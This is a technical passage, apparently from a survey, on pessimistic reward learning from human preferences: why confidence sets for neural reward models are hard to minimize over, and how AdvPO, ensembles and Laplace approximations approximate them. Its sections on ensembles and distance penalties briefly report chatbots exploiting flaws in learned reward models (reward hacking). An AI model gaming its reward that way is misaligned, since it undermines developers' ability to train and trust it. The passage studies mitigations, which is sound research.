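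The same error can affect an uncertainty penalty. Kang and Oh describe a method by Pace and colleagues (2024) that penalizes each trajectory by the largest disagreement about its reward between any two members of the confidence set. Computing this penalty requires searching the set for both the highest and the lowest reward for the trajectory. If either search misses its optimum, the penalty is too small. Kang and Oh consider both this method and FREEHAND's constrained minimization intractable with general function approximation.

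A developer can also err by *enclosing too much*, which means replacing the version space with a larger set that is easier to minimize over. The minimum over the larger set can't be higher, so it is still a valid lower bound, but it may be far too pessimistic. The ellipsoid for linear rewards was such a set, and it loosened the bound moderately. For a nonconvex reward class, an obvious choice is its *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains it, which consists of all mixtures of its members.

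In the example, every reward corresponds to a pair of coefficients, $uv$ and $u+v$. The convex hull of all such pairs is a triangle whose corners are the rewards with $u=v=2$, with $u=v=-2$, and with $u=2$ and $v=-2$. Minimizing over the part of the triangle that fits the data gives −2.73, which is also the true minimum, but the two may not match for other data.

Suppose instead that the compared responses differ by 1 in both features, again with 73 wins in 100. The gap in reward is now $uv+u+v$. The version space is a single region, and descent finds the correct worst value for the new response, 0.50, at $u=v\approx0.25$. Minimizing over the hull gives −3.44, by mixing 7% of the reward with $u=v=2$ and 93% of the reward with $u=v=-2$. Neither reward fits the data, since the first gives a gap of 8 and predicts near-unanimous choices, while the second gives a gap of 0 and predicts even ones.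 Their mixture has a gap of 0.56, which is within the slack, but no setting of the weights produces this mixture. A developer who used the hull would keep the reference response, although every reward in the version space rates the new response at least 0.5 higher.

The extra pessimism comes from mixtures in the hull of rewards that the data had ruled out. Taking the hull of only the version space would avoid it, because a policy's value is linear in the reward and so can't be lower under a mixture than under the worst reward in that mixture. But constructing this smaller hull requires finding the extreme members of the version space, which is the original problem.

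Petersen and colleagues also prove that, for any distance $\varepsilon$, however large, some mixture of networks is more than $\varepsilon$ away from every single network. This holds for common activation functions, including the ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. A small bound on the distance might have been enough, since training never reaches an exact optimum. One reason no bound exists is that their networks have unlimited weights, so scaling up the outputs scales up the distance too. If a reward class has bounded outputs, the distance is bounded but can still be large. In the example with both features, the hull lowers the worst value by 3.94, about half the range from −4 to 4 that the new response's reward can take.

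### Why success in training is not enough

Developers routinely train networks by descent on nonconvex losses, and it usually works. Fitting a reward model is also a nonconvex problem in the same weights, so the inner minimization may seem no harder in practice.

The difference is that a developer can check a fitted network. They can calculate its loss, which shows that a loss that low is achievable, and test its predictions on comparisons it hasn't seen. If both results are good, it hardly matters whether another network would have fitted slightly better.

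After the inner minimization, the developer can likewise check that the final network is in the version space and gives the policy a value of 1.49. This proves that the true worst value is *at most* 1.49. Pessimism requires a lower bound on the true worst value, which checking one network can't establish because the bound must hold for every network in the version space. Establishing it takes a *certificate*, a proof that no network in the version space gives the policy a lower value. The usual diagnostics don't reveal the failure either. In the example, the search has converged, the weights satisfy the likelihood constraint, and restarts from other positive weights all give 1.49.

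For linear rewards, the multiplier formula, which replaces the likelihood constraint with a weighted penalty, provided a certificate. The formula gives a valid lower bound for any reward class if the solver finds the exact minimum of the penalized objective. But with a neural network this minimization is also nonconvex, and if the solver stops before reaching the global minimum, the value it returns is again too high.

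Even an exact solution may leave a gap between the bound and the true worst value. In the example where the responses differ in both features, the best multiplier is about 0.44 and gives a bound of −0.08. This is much better than the hull's −3.44, but it is below zero, so it doesn't show that the new response beats the reference, even though the true worst value is 0.50. With only two weights, a computer could divide the square of possible weight values into small cells and bound the policy's value in each, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of weights.

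Exact methods exist for simpler models. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes methods that find the extreme members of a near-optimal set without listing the others. The results it lists for the highest and lowest prediction on a given input are for linear models with the logistic loss or a similar one.

### Connected regions of low loss

The trap in the first example exists because the version space is in two pieces. Experiments on *mode connectivity* suggest that the low-loss regions of real networks may often be in one piece. In these experiments, researchers train two networks from different random starting weights, then look for a path between the two sets of trained weights along which the loss stays low.

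Most of the early evidence for low-loss paths between trained networks came from small image classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found such paths for a model that generates images of flowers and for one that matches images with captions. They moved the weights towards the second network a few layers at a time and retrained after each move to bring the loss back down. Moving all the layers at once failed, and so did retraining with a simpler optimizer. They connected one pair of networks for each type of model, and in several layers the path stopped slightly short of the second network's weights.

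*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) connected two networks trained on addition modulo 97 by a path along which accuracy stays above 99.85%. The paper conjectures that the entire low-loss region is connected. Paths between trained networks can't settle this, because there may be a separate low-loss region that training never reaches. In the two-weight example, a researcher who always started from positive weights could connect every pair of trained networks and never discover the negative region, which contains the worst reward.

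The low-loss paths between trained networks are often curved. Yao and colleagues note that the midpoint of a straight line between two independently trained networks often has a high loss. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) found a sharp loss barrier even between two fine-tuned versions of the same language model. One was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Beyond the midpoint, the loss on correct answers climbed from 3.82 to 8.64. This measure is biased against the DPO model, which tends to write longer solutions, but the paper concludes that the barrier is real. Two other pairs of models showed no such barrier. Using wider networks may help, since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening is enough to produce straight low-loss paths if one also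 recalibrates the networks' outputs.

There are also proofs, mostly for shallow networks. *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer, ReLU activations and a penalty on large weights. At the smallest width that achieves the lowest possible penalized loss, only finitely many optimal settings of the weights exist, and no path of optimal settings connects them. As the width increases, these points grow into regions that eventually merge. Once there are more hidden units than data points, the set of weights with penalized loss below any given threshold is connected.

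That would require hundreds of thousands of hidden units for a large preference dataset. The theorem also assumes a strictly convex loss, and the Bradley–Terry loss isn't strictly convex in the rewards, since adding the same amount to both rewards in a pair leaves the loss unchanged. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) proves a related result for shallow networks and notes that the experiments on trained networks don't imply it. *Model Merging* (2026) says that the earlier results it reviews don't imply such a theorem for deep networks in general.

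Even a proof of connectedness for deep networks would not solve the inner minimization. Connectedness helps explain why descent can lower the loss without getting stuck, but the inner minimization lowers the policy's value and uses the loss only as a constraint. It can therefore still get stuck even if the feasible set is connected.

The two-weight reward shows this too. If there are just 15 comparisons of responses that differ only in $f_1$, with 11 wins, a slack of 2 allows $uv$ to be anywhere between about −0.08 and 2.32, and the version space is connected. A policy whose response has $f_1=-2$ and $f_2=1$ has value $-2uv+u+v$. Starting from $u=v=1$, descent raises both weights to about 1.52 and stops at a value of −1.60. The true worst value is −7.81, at $u=-2$ and $v\approx-1.16$. Paths from the stopping point to this minimum exist inside the version space, but they all raise the policy's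 value to at least zero along the way, so descent cannot follow one.

Networks in a connected region can also give very different outputs on inputs unlike the training data. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci construct a problem with five data points and infinitely many optimal networks, and show that gradient descent finds a range of them. These networks all give the same outputs on the five points, but the difference between any two grows without limit far from the data.

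*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) provides similar evidence from a reward model. It fine-tuned a vision-language model to predict people's preferences between images, then tested weights along the line between the original and fine-tuned models. Accuracy on preferences stayed above a straight-line interpolation between its values at the two ends, while accuracy on separate tests of visual understanding, such as counting objects, fell below its own interpolation. The paper explains that connectivity concerns the fine-tuning objective and doesn't constrain performance on other tasks. The original model didn't fit the preferences well, so the line doesn't lie entirely within a version space. Still, the result shows that smooth behaviour on the comparisons doesn't guarantee smooth behaviour elsewhere, and a policy's value depends on responses outside the comparisons.

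### Convex reformulations of networks

Researchers have also rewritten the training of some ReLU networks with one hidden layer as an exactly equivalent convex problem. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci credit the method to Pilanci and Ergen (2020). On a fixed dataset, each hidden unit is active for some data points and inactive for the rest. With this *activation pattern* fixed, the unit's output on the dataset is linear in its incoming weights. The method lists every possible pattern, gives each one its own weights, and adds linear constraints to keep the weights consistent with their pattern. The penalty on large weights also becomes convex. If the original network is wide enough, both problems have the same optimal value.

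In principle, the same approach can handle the inner minimization. A developer would add the policy's responses to the dataset, list the patterns, and minimize the policy's value subject to limits on the loss and on the total size of the weights. This program is convex if the network is wide enough, because the average of two networks in the class is then also in the class, which is not true for fixed-size networks.

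The difficulty is the number of patterns, which grows as $r(n/r)^r$ for $n$ data points whose features span $r$ dimensions. With 1,000 points and 20 dimensions, that expression is about $10^{35}$. In practice, researchers use a random sample of patterns. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) cites a proof by Kim and Pilanci (2024) that a sampled version of the problem comes within a logarithmic factor of the best training objective.

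Such a guarantee is useful for fitting, where any good network is enough. In the inner minimization, however, leaving out patterns removes candidate rewards, possibly including the worst one. The computed minimum can then be too high, as it can when the search is incomplete, even if the solver solves the sampled problem exactly.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) applies the reformulation to preference data. The method freezes a language model and uses its internal features as inputs to a small network with one hidden layer, which is trained with sampled patterns. It then freezes the hidden layer and fits only the output weights by logistic regression on preferences. This last step is convex because the preference score is linear in the remaining weights, as it is with known features. The method needed as little as 17.6% of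 the computation that DPO used. However, it finds one good fit, not the worst reward among many. A version space built from the last step would exclude every reward that requires different hidden features.

Other reformulations handle products of weights like the $uv$ in the example. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) studies deep networks without activation functions, whose output depends on a product of weight matrices. It replaces the products with new variables restricted to a convex set called a completely positive cone, which leaves the best achievable loss unchanged. According to the paper, an existing regression method is still the direct way to solve the training problem it studies, and the main value of the new form is structural.

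A convex problem can still be hard to solve if there is no efficient way to check whether a point belongs to the feasible set. *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025) uses a similar cone for networks whose weights take only a few values. According to the paper, the exact convex form doesn't make training possible in polynomial time, because checking membership in the cone becomes the hard step. The paper also reports that the method based on activation patterns doesn't readily extend to smooth activation functions such as GeLU, which many language models use.

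## Why neural reward models have no closed-form confidence set

The ellipsoid for linear rewards has a centre (the fitted weights), a shape (the data matrix) and a radius. With two features, these amount to six numbers, and a short formula uses them to compute the worst value of any policy, including policies not considered when the data were collected. A set with such a description is *explicit*. The version space of a neural reward class is *implicit*, because its definition lets us test whether a given network belongs to the set but gives no formula for a policy's worst value over the set.

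### Testing one reward is easy

To test whether a network is in the confidence set, a developer runs it on both options in every recorded comparison, adds up the log-likelihood and checks whether the total is within the slack of the best fit. For 170,000 comparisons this takes 340,000 evaluations, which is less computation than one pass of training. Training gives only an approximate value for the best fit's log-likelihood, but an error there can only enlarge the set.

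For a convex set, tests like this are nearly enough to find the extreme member, because each failed test narrows the search. The log-likelihood of a linear reward is concave in its weights, so if some weights fail the test, every member of the version space lies on the side of them where the log-likelihood initially increases. The search can discard the other side, and repeated cuts close in on the minimum.

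With a neural network, the same cut can discard the worst reward. In the earlier two-weight example, the comparisons constrained $uv$ to between 0.56 and 1.46, and the policy's value was $u+v$. The weights $u=v=0.5$ fail the test because $uv$ is 0.25. The log-likelihood rises as both weights grow, so the cut keeps only weights with $u+v>1$ and discards the worst reward, which is at $u=-2$ and $v\approx-0.73$.

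### No single shape

A covariance matrix can't describe this version space either. An ellipsoid that contains the good fits $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ also contains $(0,0)$, which fits badly. An ellipsoid around the positive region alone leaves out the worst reward.

The data also leave many weights unidentified. Multiplying all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 does not change the function the network computes. The set of good fits therefore extends along curves where the weights change greatly but the rewards stay the same. A covariance matrix for the weights would show large uncertainty in these directions, although this uncertainty affects no policy.

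An alternative is to describe the set by predictions instead of weights. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, do this in the theory behind a method for choosing which recorded trajectories people should compare. Their set contains every reward $r$ in the class with

$$\sum_i\big(\Delta_r(i)-\Delta_{\hat r}(i)\big)^2\le\beta,$$

where $\Delta_r(i)$ is the gap that $r$ predicts between the two trajectories in the $i$-th comparison. In terms of these gaps, the set lies in a ball with a known centre and radius. However, a policy's value depends on trajectories outside the recorded pairs. For linear rewards with sufficiently varied data, the recorded gaps determine the weights, and the weights determine every other gap. Many different networks can produce the same recorded gaps, and finding the one that rates a new policy lowest is the inner minimization again.

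### A radius that nobody can calibrate

Even with a shape, the set needs a radius large enough to include the true reward with the stated probability. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, give one of the few explicit values. They study a learner that repeatedly chooses two options and sees which one a person prefers. For rewards between $-S$ and $S$, their slack in log-likelihood after $t$ comparisons is

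$$\beta_t=\tfrac52+60(2S+1)\log\frac{N\,(e+\log(1+t))}{\delta}.$$

The *covering number* $N$ is the number of functions needed to approximate, to a fixed precision, the loss of every reward in the class. Suppose rewards span a range of 3, so $S=1.5$, with $t=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Then the slack is about 1,265 even if $N$ is 1. A reward that rates all options equally has a log-likelihood of $-693$ on 1,000 comparisons, and no reward's log-likelihood can exceed zero, so a slack of 1,265 doesn't exclude even this reward. For a single reward chosen in advance, the argument from Markov's inequality needed a slack of only $\log(1/0.05)\approx3$. The formula's constants are too large for use in a working system, though they are adequate for a proof about growth rates.

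For neural networks, the covering number $N$ makes the problem worse. With the same bounds on rewards, the log-likelihoods of two rewards can differ by at most 3 per comparison. The confidence set therefore contains the whole class once $\log N$ exceeds about one-eightieth of the number of comparisons, or about 2,100 for 170,000 comparisons. Standard bounds on $\log N$ grow at least in proportion to the number of weights, and a reward model built from a language model has billions of weights. Even if these bounds greatly overstate the true covering number, they don't give a usable radius.

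Other analyses leave the constants unspecified. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) set their radius to an unknown constant times $\log(N/\delta)/n$ and state that its exact value "cannot be estimated". Their practical method replaces it with a coefficient the developer tunes. Tuning may produce good policies, but the set then has no stated probability of containing the true reward.

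### Pointwise widths

Pace and colleagues measure uncertainty one trajectory at a time. The *pointwise width* is the largest disagreement between any two members of the version space about a trajectory's reward:

$$w(\tau)=\max_{r,r'\in\mathcal R}|r(\tau)-r'(\tau)|.$$

Subtracting the width $w(\tau)$ from the fitted reward $\hat r(\tau)$ gives a valid lower bound on the true reward $r^\star(\tau)$ whenever the version space contains $r^\star$. The fitted reward is also in the version space, so $\hat r(\tau)-r^\star(\tau)$ can't exceed $w(\tau)$, and $\hat r-w$ is at most $r^\star$ on every trajectory. The width doesn't depend on the policy, so someone who knew it could use $\hat r-w$ as an ordinary reward and run standard reinforcement learning, with no further minimization.

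But computing the width takes two searches of the version space, one for the trajectory's highest reward and one for its lowest, and each is an instance of the same hard problem. So the method replaces one search per policy with two for every trajectory the policy might produce. The analysis by Pace and colleagues assumes that these searches return exact answers.

The resulting bound is also looser. In the first example, the gap between the rewards of A and B can range from 0.65 to 1.58. Subtracting the width of that range, 0.93, from the estimate of 1.10 gives a lower bound of 0.17, but the true minimum is 0.65.

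The width for the reward of A alone never falls below 1.9, however many people compare A with B. This is the same problem that made FREEHAND's reference term necessary. Pace and colleagues avoid it in their proof by measuring value relative to a reference distribution. Ben Yahmed and colleagues instead define the width for a pair of options as the largest disagreement about the gap between their rewards, which comparisons can shrink. They acknowledge that computing this width efficiently for general reward classes remains an open problem.

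### One joint worst reward or many separate ones

Penalizing each response separately amounts to giving each response its own worst reward. The max-min objective uses one reward for the whole policy. For any policy,

$$\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{r\in\mathcal R}r(\tau)\Big]\ \le\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi}[r(\tau)],$$

because choosing a different reward for each trajectory can only lower the average further.

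In the example of the chatbot with two features, suppose a policy gives a joking response half the time, with the shift $(1,1)$, and a solemn one half the time, with the shift $(1,-1)$. Its average shift is $(1,0)$, so its estimated value is 1.0 and its worst value is 0.80, the same as the plain policy's. Penalizing the responses separately subtracts 1.02 from each, which gives a worst value of −0.02. This is too low because the joking response is worst if people dislike jokes and the solemn one is worst if people love them, and no single reward makes both true. A developer who used separate penalties would prefer the reference policy, although the mixed policy's value is at least 0.80 higher under every reward in the ellipsoid.

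Penalizing each step of a trajectory separately adds more pessimism. In the earlier example with two actions, the two candidate rewards each counted the uses of a different action. A trajectory that uses each action once is worth 1 under both, so its width is zero. But the candidates differ by 1 on each step, and summing these widths gives a penalty of 2. The practical method of Pace and colleagues sums penalties over steps this way.

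Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, prove the comparison for ellipsoids, where it follows from the fact that the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms. They conclude that joint pessimism is more effective at improving policies, but the inequality shows only that joint pessimism gives a tighter bound at the same radius. A developer can weaken a separate penalty by lowering its coefficient, so experiments are needed to determine which method trains better policies.

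### An ellipsoid on last-layer features

Zhang and colleagues built a method called AdvPO, short for adversarial policy optimization, on a joint worst reward. They begin with a max-min objective over all the weights of the reward network and call its inner minimization intractable. They then hold the network fixed up to its last layer. That layer computes the reward as $\phi^\top e$, where $e$ is the network's internal summary of the prompt and response, called an *embedding*, and $\phi$ is a vector of weights. Only $\phi$ varies, within the ellipsoid

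$$(\phi-\hat\phi)^\top M\,(\phi-\hat\phi)\le b^2,\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_{i}\big(e_{i}e_{i}^\top+e_i'e_i'^\top\big),$$

where $e_i$ and $e_i'$ are the embeddings of the two responses in the $i$-th comparison. The formula for linear rewards then solves the inner minimization, with the policy's average embedding minus that of a set of reference responses as the feature shift. The cost depends on the length of the embedding, not on the number of weights in the network.

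This assumes that the true reward is also nearly linear in these embeddings. Zhang and colleagues derive this near-linearity for an infinitely wide network with a positive definite *neural tangent kernel*, a matrix that describes how such a network responds to training. The true reward then equals a linear function of the embedding plus a bounded term, which they drop because its bound is the same for every response. Keeping it would not change which policy ranks first, but it would add to the possible loss, so the guarantee means little if the term is large compared with real differences in reward.

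For a real network of finite width, the method searches too small a set of rewards. It searches only rewards that reuse the fitted network's embeddings, so a network that fits the comparisons equally well with different internal features is never a candidate for the worst reward. Because the developer trained the whole network on the comparisons, the embeddings also depend on that data, and the ellipsoid doesn't account for the other embeddings that training might have produced.

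The matrix $M$ can make the ellipsoid too small even within the last layer, because it adds up the embeddings of single responses, while comparisons give information only about differences between them. For example, comparing the earlier options with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ tests only the second feature. With 100 such comparisons, $b=2$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the ellipsoid still restricts the weight on the first feature to within 0.2 of its estimate. A matrix of differences, such as the one Zhu and colleagues use, would leave that weight unconstrained except by $\lambda$.

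Zhang and colleagues also tune the radius. They try $b^2=1$, 5, 10 and 15, then keep the value that stabilizes the measured uncertainty late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. This procedure doesn't check whether the ellipsoid contains the true weights.

### How AdvPO performed

In the first experiments, a reward model with 13 billion weights acted as the judge in place of people, so the true reward was known. It labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They trained a 7-billion-weight reward model on these labels and optimized a chatbot against it for 1,500 steps, with no penalty for drifting from its starting point. Under PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's reward eventually fell. AdvPO largely prevented the fall. The last-layer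 uncertainty also grew as the learned reward moved away from the judge's. This supports using the uncertainty as a warning signal, but does not show that it is large enough to bound the error.

The second set of experiments trained 7-billion-parameter models on real human preferences from two public datasets: Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the two systems' responses in both orders, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won, tied and lost.

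| Opponent of AdvPO | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Last-layer uncertainty, separate penalties | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-weight models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Ensemble of five lightweight adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
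| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won more often than it lost against every opponent, but pessimism explains only part of this. On summaries, it beat a version of itself without reference responses by 74 to 17. Much of its advantage therefore came from the references, which were of high quality on that dataset. Against PPO with the same kind of references, the margin shrank to 55 to 39. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

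The third row comes closest to testing joint against separate pessimism. But AdvPO also had reference responses there, and the table doesn't compare separate penalties with AdvPO without references, which would isolate the effect. Zhang and colleagues also used different rules to choose the final model. For PPO, they took the version with the highest validation reward, while for AdvPO they also required that its uncertainty had not kept increasing.

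### A fixed encoder

The formula for linear rewards would be exact if a developer froze the *encoder*, the network that produces the features, before looking at any comparisons, and if the true reward were linear in those features. Feng and Pilanci's method comes close to this, but like AdvPO, it can't represent rewards that need other features.

Miao and colleagues also hold an encoder fixed while they optimize the policy, but their penalty has a different basis. For a response with internal representation $s$, they subtract a multiple of

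$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of responses from the chatbot before reinforcement learning. The expression resembles the penalty for linear rewards, but the comparisons don't enter $\mu$ or $\Sigma_0$, except through their effect on the encoder. In the linear case, the data matrix grows with each comparison and the penalty shrinks. Here the distance has no such tendency, because $\Sigma_0$ measures how varied the starting chatbot's responses are. A response can be typical of that chatbot even if no comparison tested its distinguishing qualities.

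Miao and colleagues compute the reward from $s$ with a small nonlinear network instead of a linear layer. The set of plausible weights for that network is again implicit, so the distance isn't the solution of an inner minimization over them. They also train the encoder to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. If the recorded pairs never differed in humour, the encoder may discard it, and the penalty then can't reflect uncertainty about humour.

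The distance does help detect responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. The researchers had GPT-4 label such responses, which were consistently outliers for four language models. They report that the pattern did not appear in the feature space of a standard reward model. Zhang and colleagues found a useful signal in that kind of space, but they measured distance from the preference data and checked it against a simulated judge. Together, these results suggest that a distance penalty depends heavily on which features and reference data a developer chooses.

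### Ensembles

An ensemble replaces the version space with a few networks. A developer trains $K$ reward models with different random seeds or on different resamples of the data, then scores a response by their lowest reward, or by their average reward minus a multiple of their variance. The method needs no linear features or covariance matrix. It assumes a few trained networks show how much the plausible rewards can differ.

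An ensemble searches too little of the version space because training favors parameters that fit the data well, while the worst reward usually lies at the edge of that space. In the two-weight example, every fully trained member has $uv\approx0.995$, and the lowest value any of them can give the policy is −2.50. The true minimum is −2.73.

Second, a few members can't represent many separate possibilities. Suppose the reward is a sum of 30 copies of that one, and training independently settles each copy at $u=v=1$ or $u=v=-1$ with equal probability. The policy's value under one member is then a sum of 30 terms, each 2 or −2, and the lowest value among five members is typically about −13. A reward with $u=-2$ and $v\approx-0.5$ in every copy fits the data just as well and gives the policy a value of −75.

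The first large studies of reward-model ensembles for chatbots date from 2023. Miao et al. credit Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. with showing that ensembles can reduce the exploitation of reward models. Eisenstein et al. are more guarded in their subtitle, which says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. For example, reward models often favour longer responses even when the extra length doesn't help. If every member has learned this bias, their scores for a long, empty response agree, so it receives no penalty. Members are more likely to share errors when they share components. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from different pretraining runs often disagree, but pretraining several language models is expensive. Zhang and colleagues started all the members of their main ensemble from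 one pretrained model. In the practical version of the method by Yang and colleagues, the members share everything except the last layer, so they differ only in how they weight the same features.

The experiments give indirect evidence of this limit. In the simulated setting of Zhang and colleagues, disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with the error on summaries, and increasing the ensemble to five models didn't fix this. They attribute this to the models' small size, which would also produce errors that all members share.

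A more recent comparison comes from Miao and colleagues in 2025, who tested their method against several ensembles, with GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts about helpfulness, their full method had these results:

| Language model | Against the lowest reward in the ensemble | Against the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 45.5% wins, 16.7% losses | 50.9% wins, 13.6% losses |
| Mistral-7B | 61.9% wins, 14.3% losses | 47.5% wins, 16.2% losses |
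| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% wins, 16.3% losses | 38.1% wins, 19.9% losses |

Taking the lowest reward made the ensemble a stronger opponent than averaging for Llama2, but a weaker one for Mistral and Qwen. The other three test sets show the same pattern. So taking the minimum was not reliably better than averaging, which involves no pessimism. These experiments didn't measure how often the ensemble members made the same mistake, so they can't show whether shared errors were the cause.

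### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation builds an ellipsoid from the curvature of the log-likelihood at the fitted weights. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-likelihood at the fitted weights $\hat w$, and let $q$ be the gradient of the policy's value there. Treating the log-likelihood as quadratic and the value as linear gives the approximate worst value

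$$J(\pi;\hat w)-\sqrt{2\zeta}\,\sqrt{q^\top H^{-1}q}.$$

The assumption is that both approximations hold throughout the version space. This is nearly true for linear rewards with plenty of data, but for a network it may be true only close to the fitted weights.

In the two-weight example, the fitted weights are $u=v\approx1$, the policy's estimated value is about 2.0 and the slack is 2. The formula gives a worst value of 1.54. This is close to 1.49, where descent stopped, and far from the true minimum of −2.73, because curvature at one good fit carries no information about a separate region. The ellipsoid also includes weights that fit poorly. The log-likelihood has no curvature in the direction that raises $u$ and lowers $v$ equally, so the ellipsoid extends without limit in that direction and includes $u=2$ and $v=0$, whose log-likelihood is about 11 below the best.

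Directions without curvature also make $H$ impossible to invert. The usual remedy is to add a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, which corresponds to a prior belief that the weights are small. In an untested direction, $\lambda$ alone determines the penalty. With a slack of 2 and a gradient of length 1 in that direction, the penalty is 2 for $\lambda=1$ and 20 for $\lambda=0.01$. Whether a policy with untested qualities can win therefore depends on the developer's prior rather than on the comparisons.

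For a network with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so a developer must simplify it or use only the last layer. The reward is linear in the last layer's weights, and $H$ is then a sum over comparisons of the squared differences in embeddings, weighted by the slope of the sigmoid. Using differences avoids AdvPO's problem with single embeddings, but the last-layer method still leaves out rewards that need different features.

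Zhang and colleagues tested a related Bayesian method, a Gaussian process on last-layer embeddings, using 2,000 randomly chosen training points. Its uncertainty depends only on how a new embedding relates to those points, not on the rewards observed there. On dialogue, the method performed much like their ellipsoid. On summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the learned reward still agreed with the simulated judge. A penalty based on that uncertainty would have held back training before there was any error to prevent.

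Laplace approximations have also helped to choose which comparisons to request. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, by Lindner and colleagues (2021), on ten simulated robot-arm tasks with ten comparisons per task. It reached an average score of 57.0, compared with 30.4 for a method that selects the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees most and 65.3 for Yang and colleagues' own method. Choosing comparisons only requires the approximation to rank them by how informative they are, whereas a lower bound on a policy's value also requires the size of the uncertainty to be right.

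## What "intractable" means, and what has been proved

Researchers developed ensembles, last-layer ellipsoids and similar substitutes because they consider the exact inner minimization intractable. "Intractable" can mean that the minimum has no closed form, that the problem is nonconvex, that a given subroutine is not enough to solve it, or that it is NP-hard. Of these, only NP-hardness rules out a fast algorithm that works on every instance, assuming P does not equal NP, as most researchers believe.

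### Four meanings

The lack of a *closed form* is the mildest obstacle. For linear rewards, the inner minimization over the exact likelihood set has no closed form, but standard solvers handle it easily.

When a problem is *nonconvex*, a search in small steps can stop in the wrong place, but a different method may still work. *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a single ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,w^\top x)$ for an input $x$. Suppose some weights $w$ reproduce the data exactly. The squared error is nonconvex in $w$, because it is flat where the ReLU outputs zero and then falls as the output approaches a positive target. But a perfect fit must have $w^\top x=y$ for every example with a positive target $y$, and $w^\top x\le 0$ for every example with a target of zero. These conditions are linear, so a linear program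 finds the weights quickly. Conversely, a convex problem can be hard, as in the earlier example of the completely positive cones.

An algorithm is *oracle-efficient* if it needs only a modest number of calls to an oracle, a subroutine assumed to solve a stated problem. For preference data, the oracle might fit the reward class to any list of comparisons. A negative result about oracle-efficiency, such as the one for the reinforcement learning algorithm OLIVE, shows that a modest number of calls to a particular oracle isn't enough, though a stronger oracle might be.

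*NP-hardness* describes a whole family of problems. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables in a formula satisfies all its clauses, each of which looks like "$x_1$ or not $x_7$ or $x_{11}$". To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, one usually gives a *reduction*, a fast procedure that turns any 3-SAT formula into an instance of the new problem whose solution reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. The instances grow with the formulas, so NP-hardness can't be a property of one network with one dataset, and it concerns only the hardest instances in the family.

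### Claims in papers on preference data

Zhan and colleagues call the max-min step of FREEHAND, which combines the inner minimization and the outer search, "computationally hard in general." They don't specify which part is hard or in what sense, and they give no proof or reference. Kang and Oh also consider the problem intractable without proving it. They further object that the problem has three nested levels when the dynamics are unknown, because the method must search over policies, rewards and dynamics. But nesting alone doesn't make a problem hard. The max-min problem with linear rewards was also nested, and swapping the maximum and minimum made it tractable.

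Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, write that building confidence sets and optimizing over them makes earlier methods "computationally intractable in practice". Their comparison lists a tractable implementation for the linear method of Zhu and colleagues, but not for FREEHAND or the method of Pace and colleagues. "Intractable" here describes whether people can run a method, not the complexity of the underlying problem. Wang and Zhou count their own method as tractable, although it still minimizes over a general class of rewards and dynamics, using penalties instead of constraints.

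Other papers make weaker claims. Kim and colleagues say only that the nonconvex problems in pessimistic methods "can be intractable". Ben Yahmed and colleagues call the efficient computation of widths an open problem, which means only that nobody knows an efficient method. The hardness result that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite concerns optimism and doesn't transfer to pessimism.

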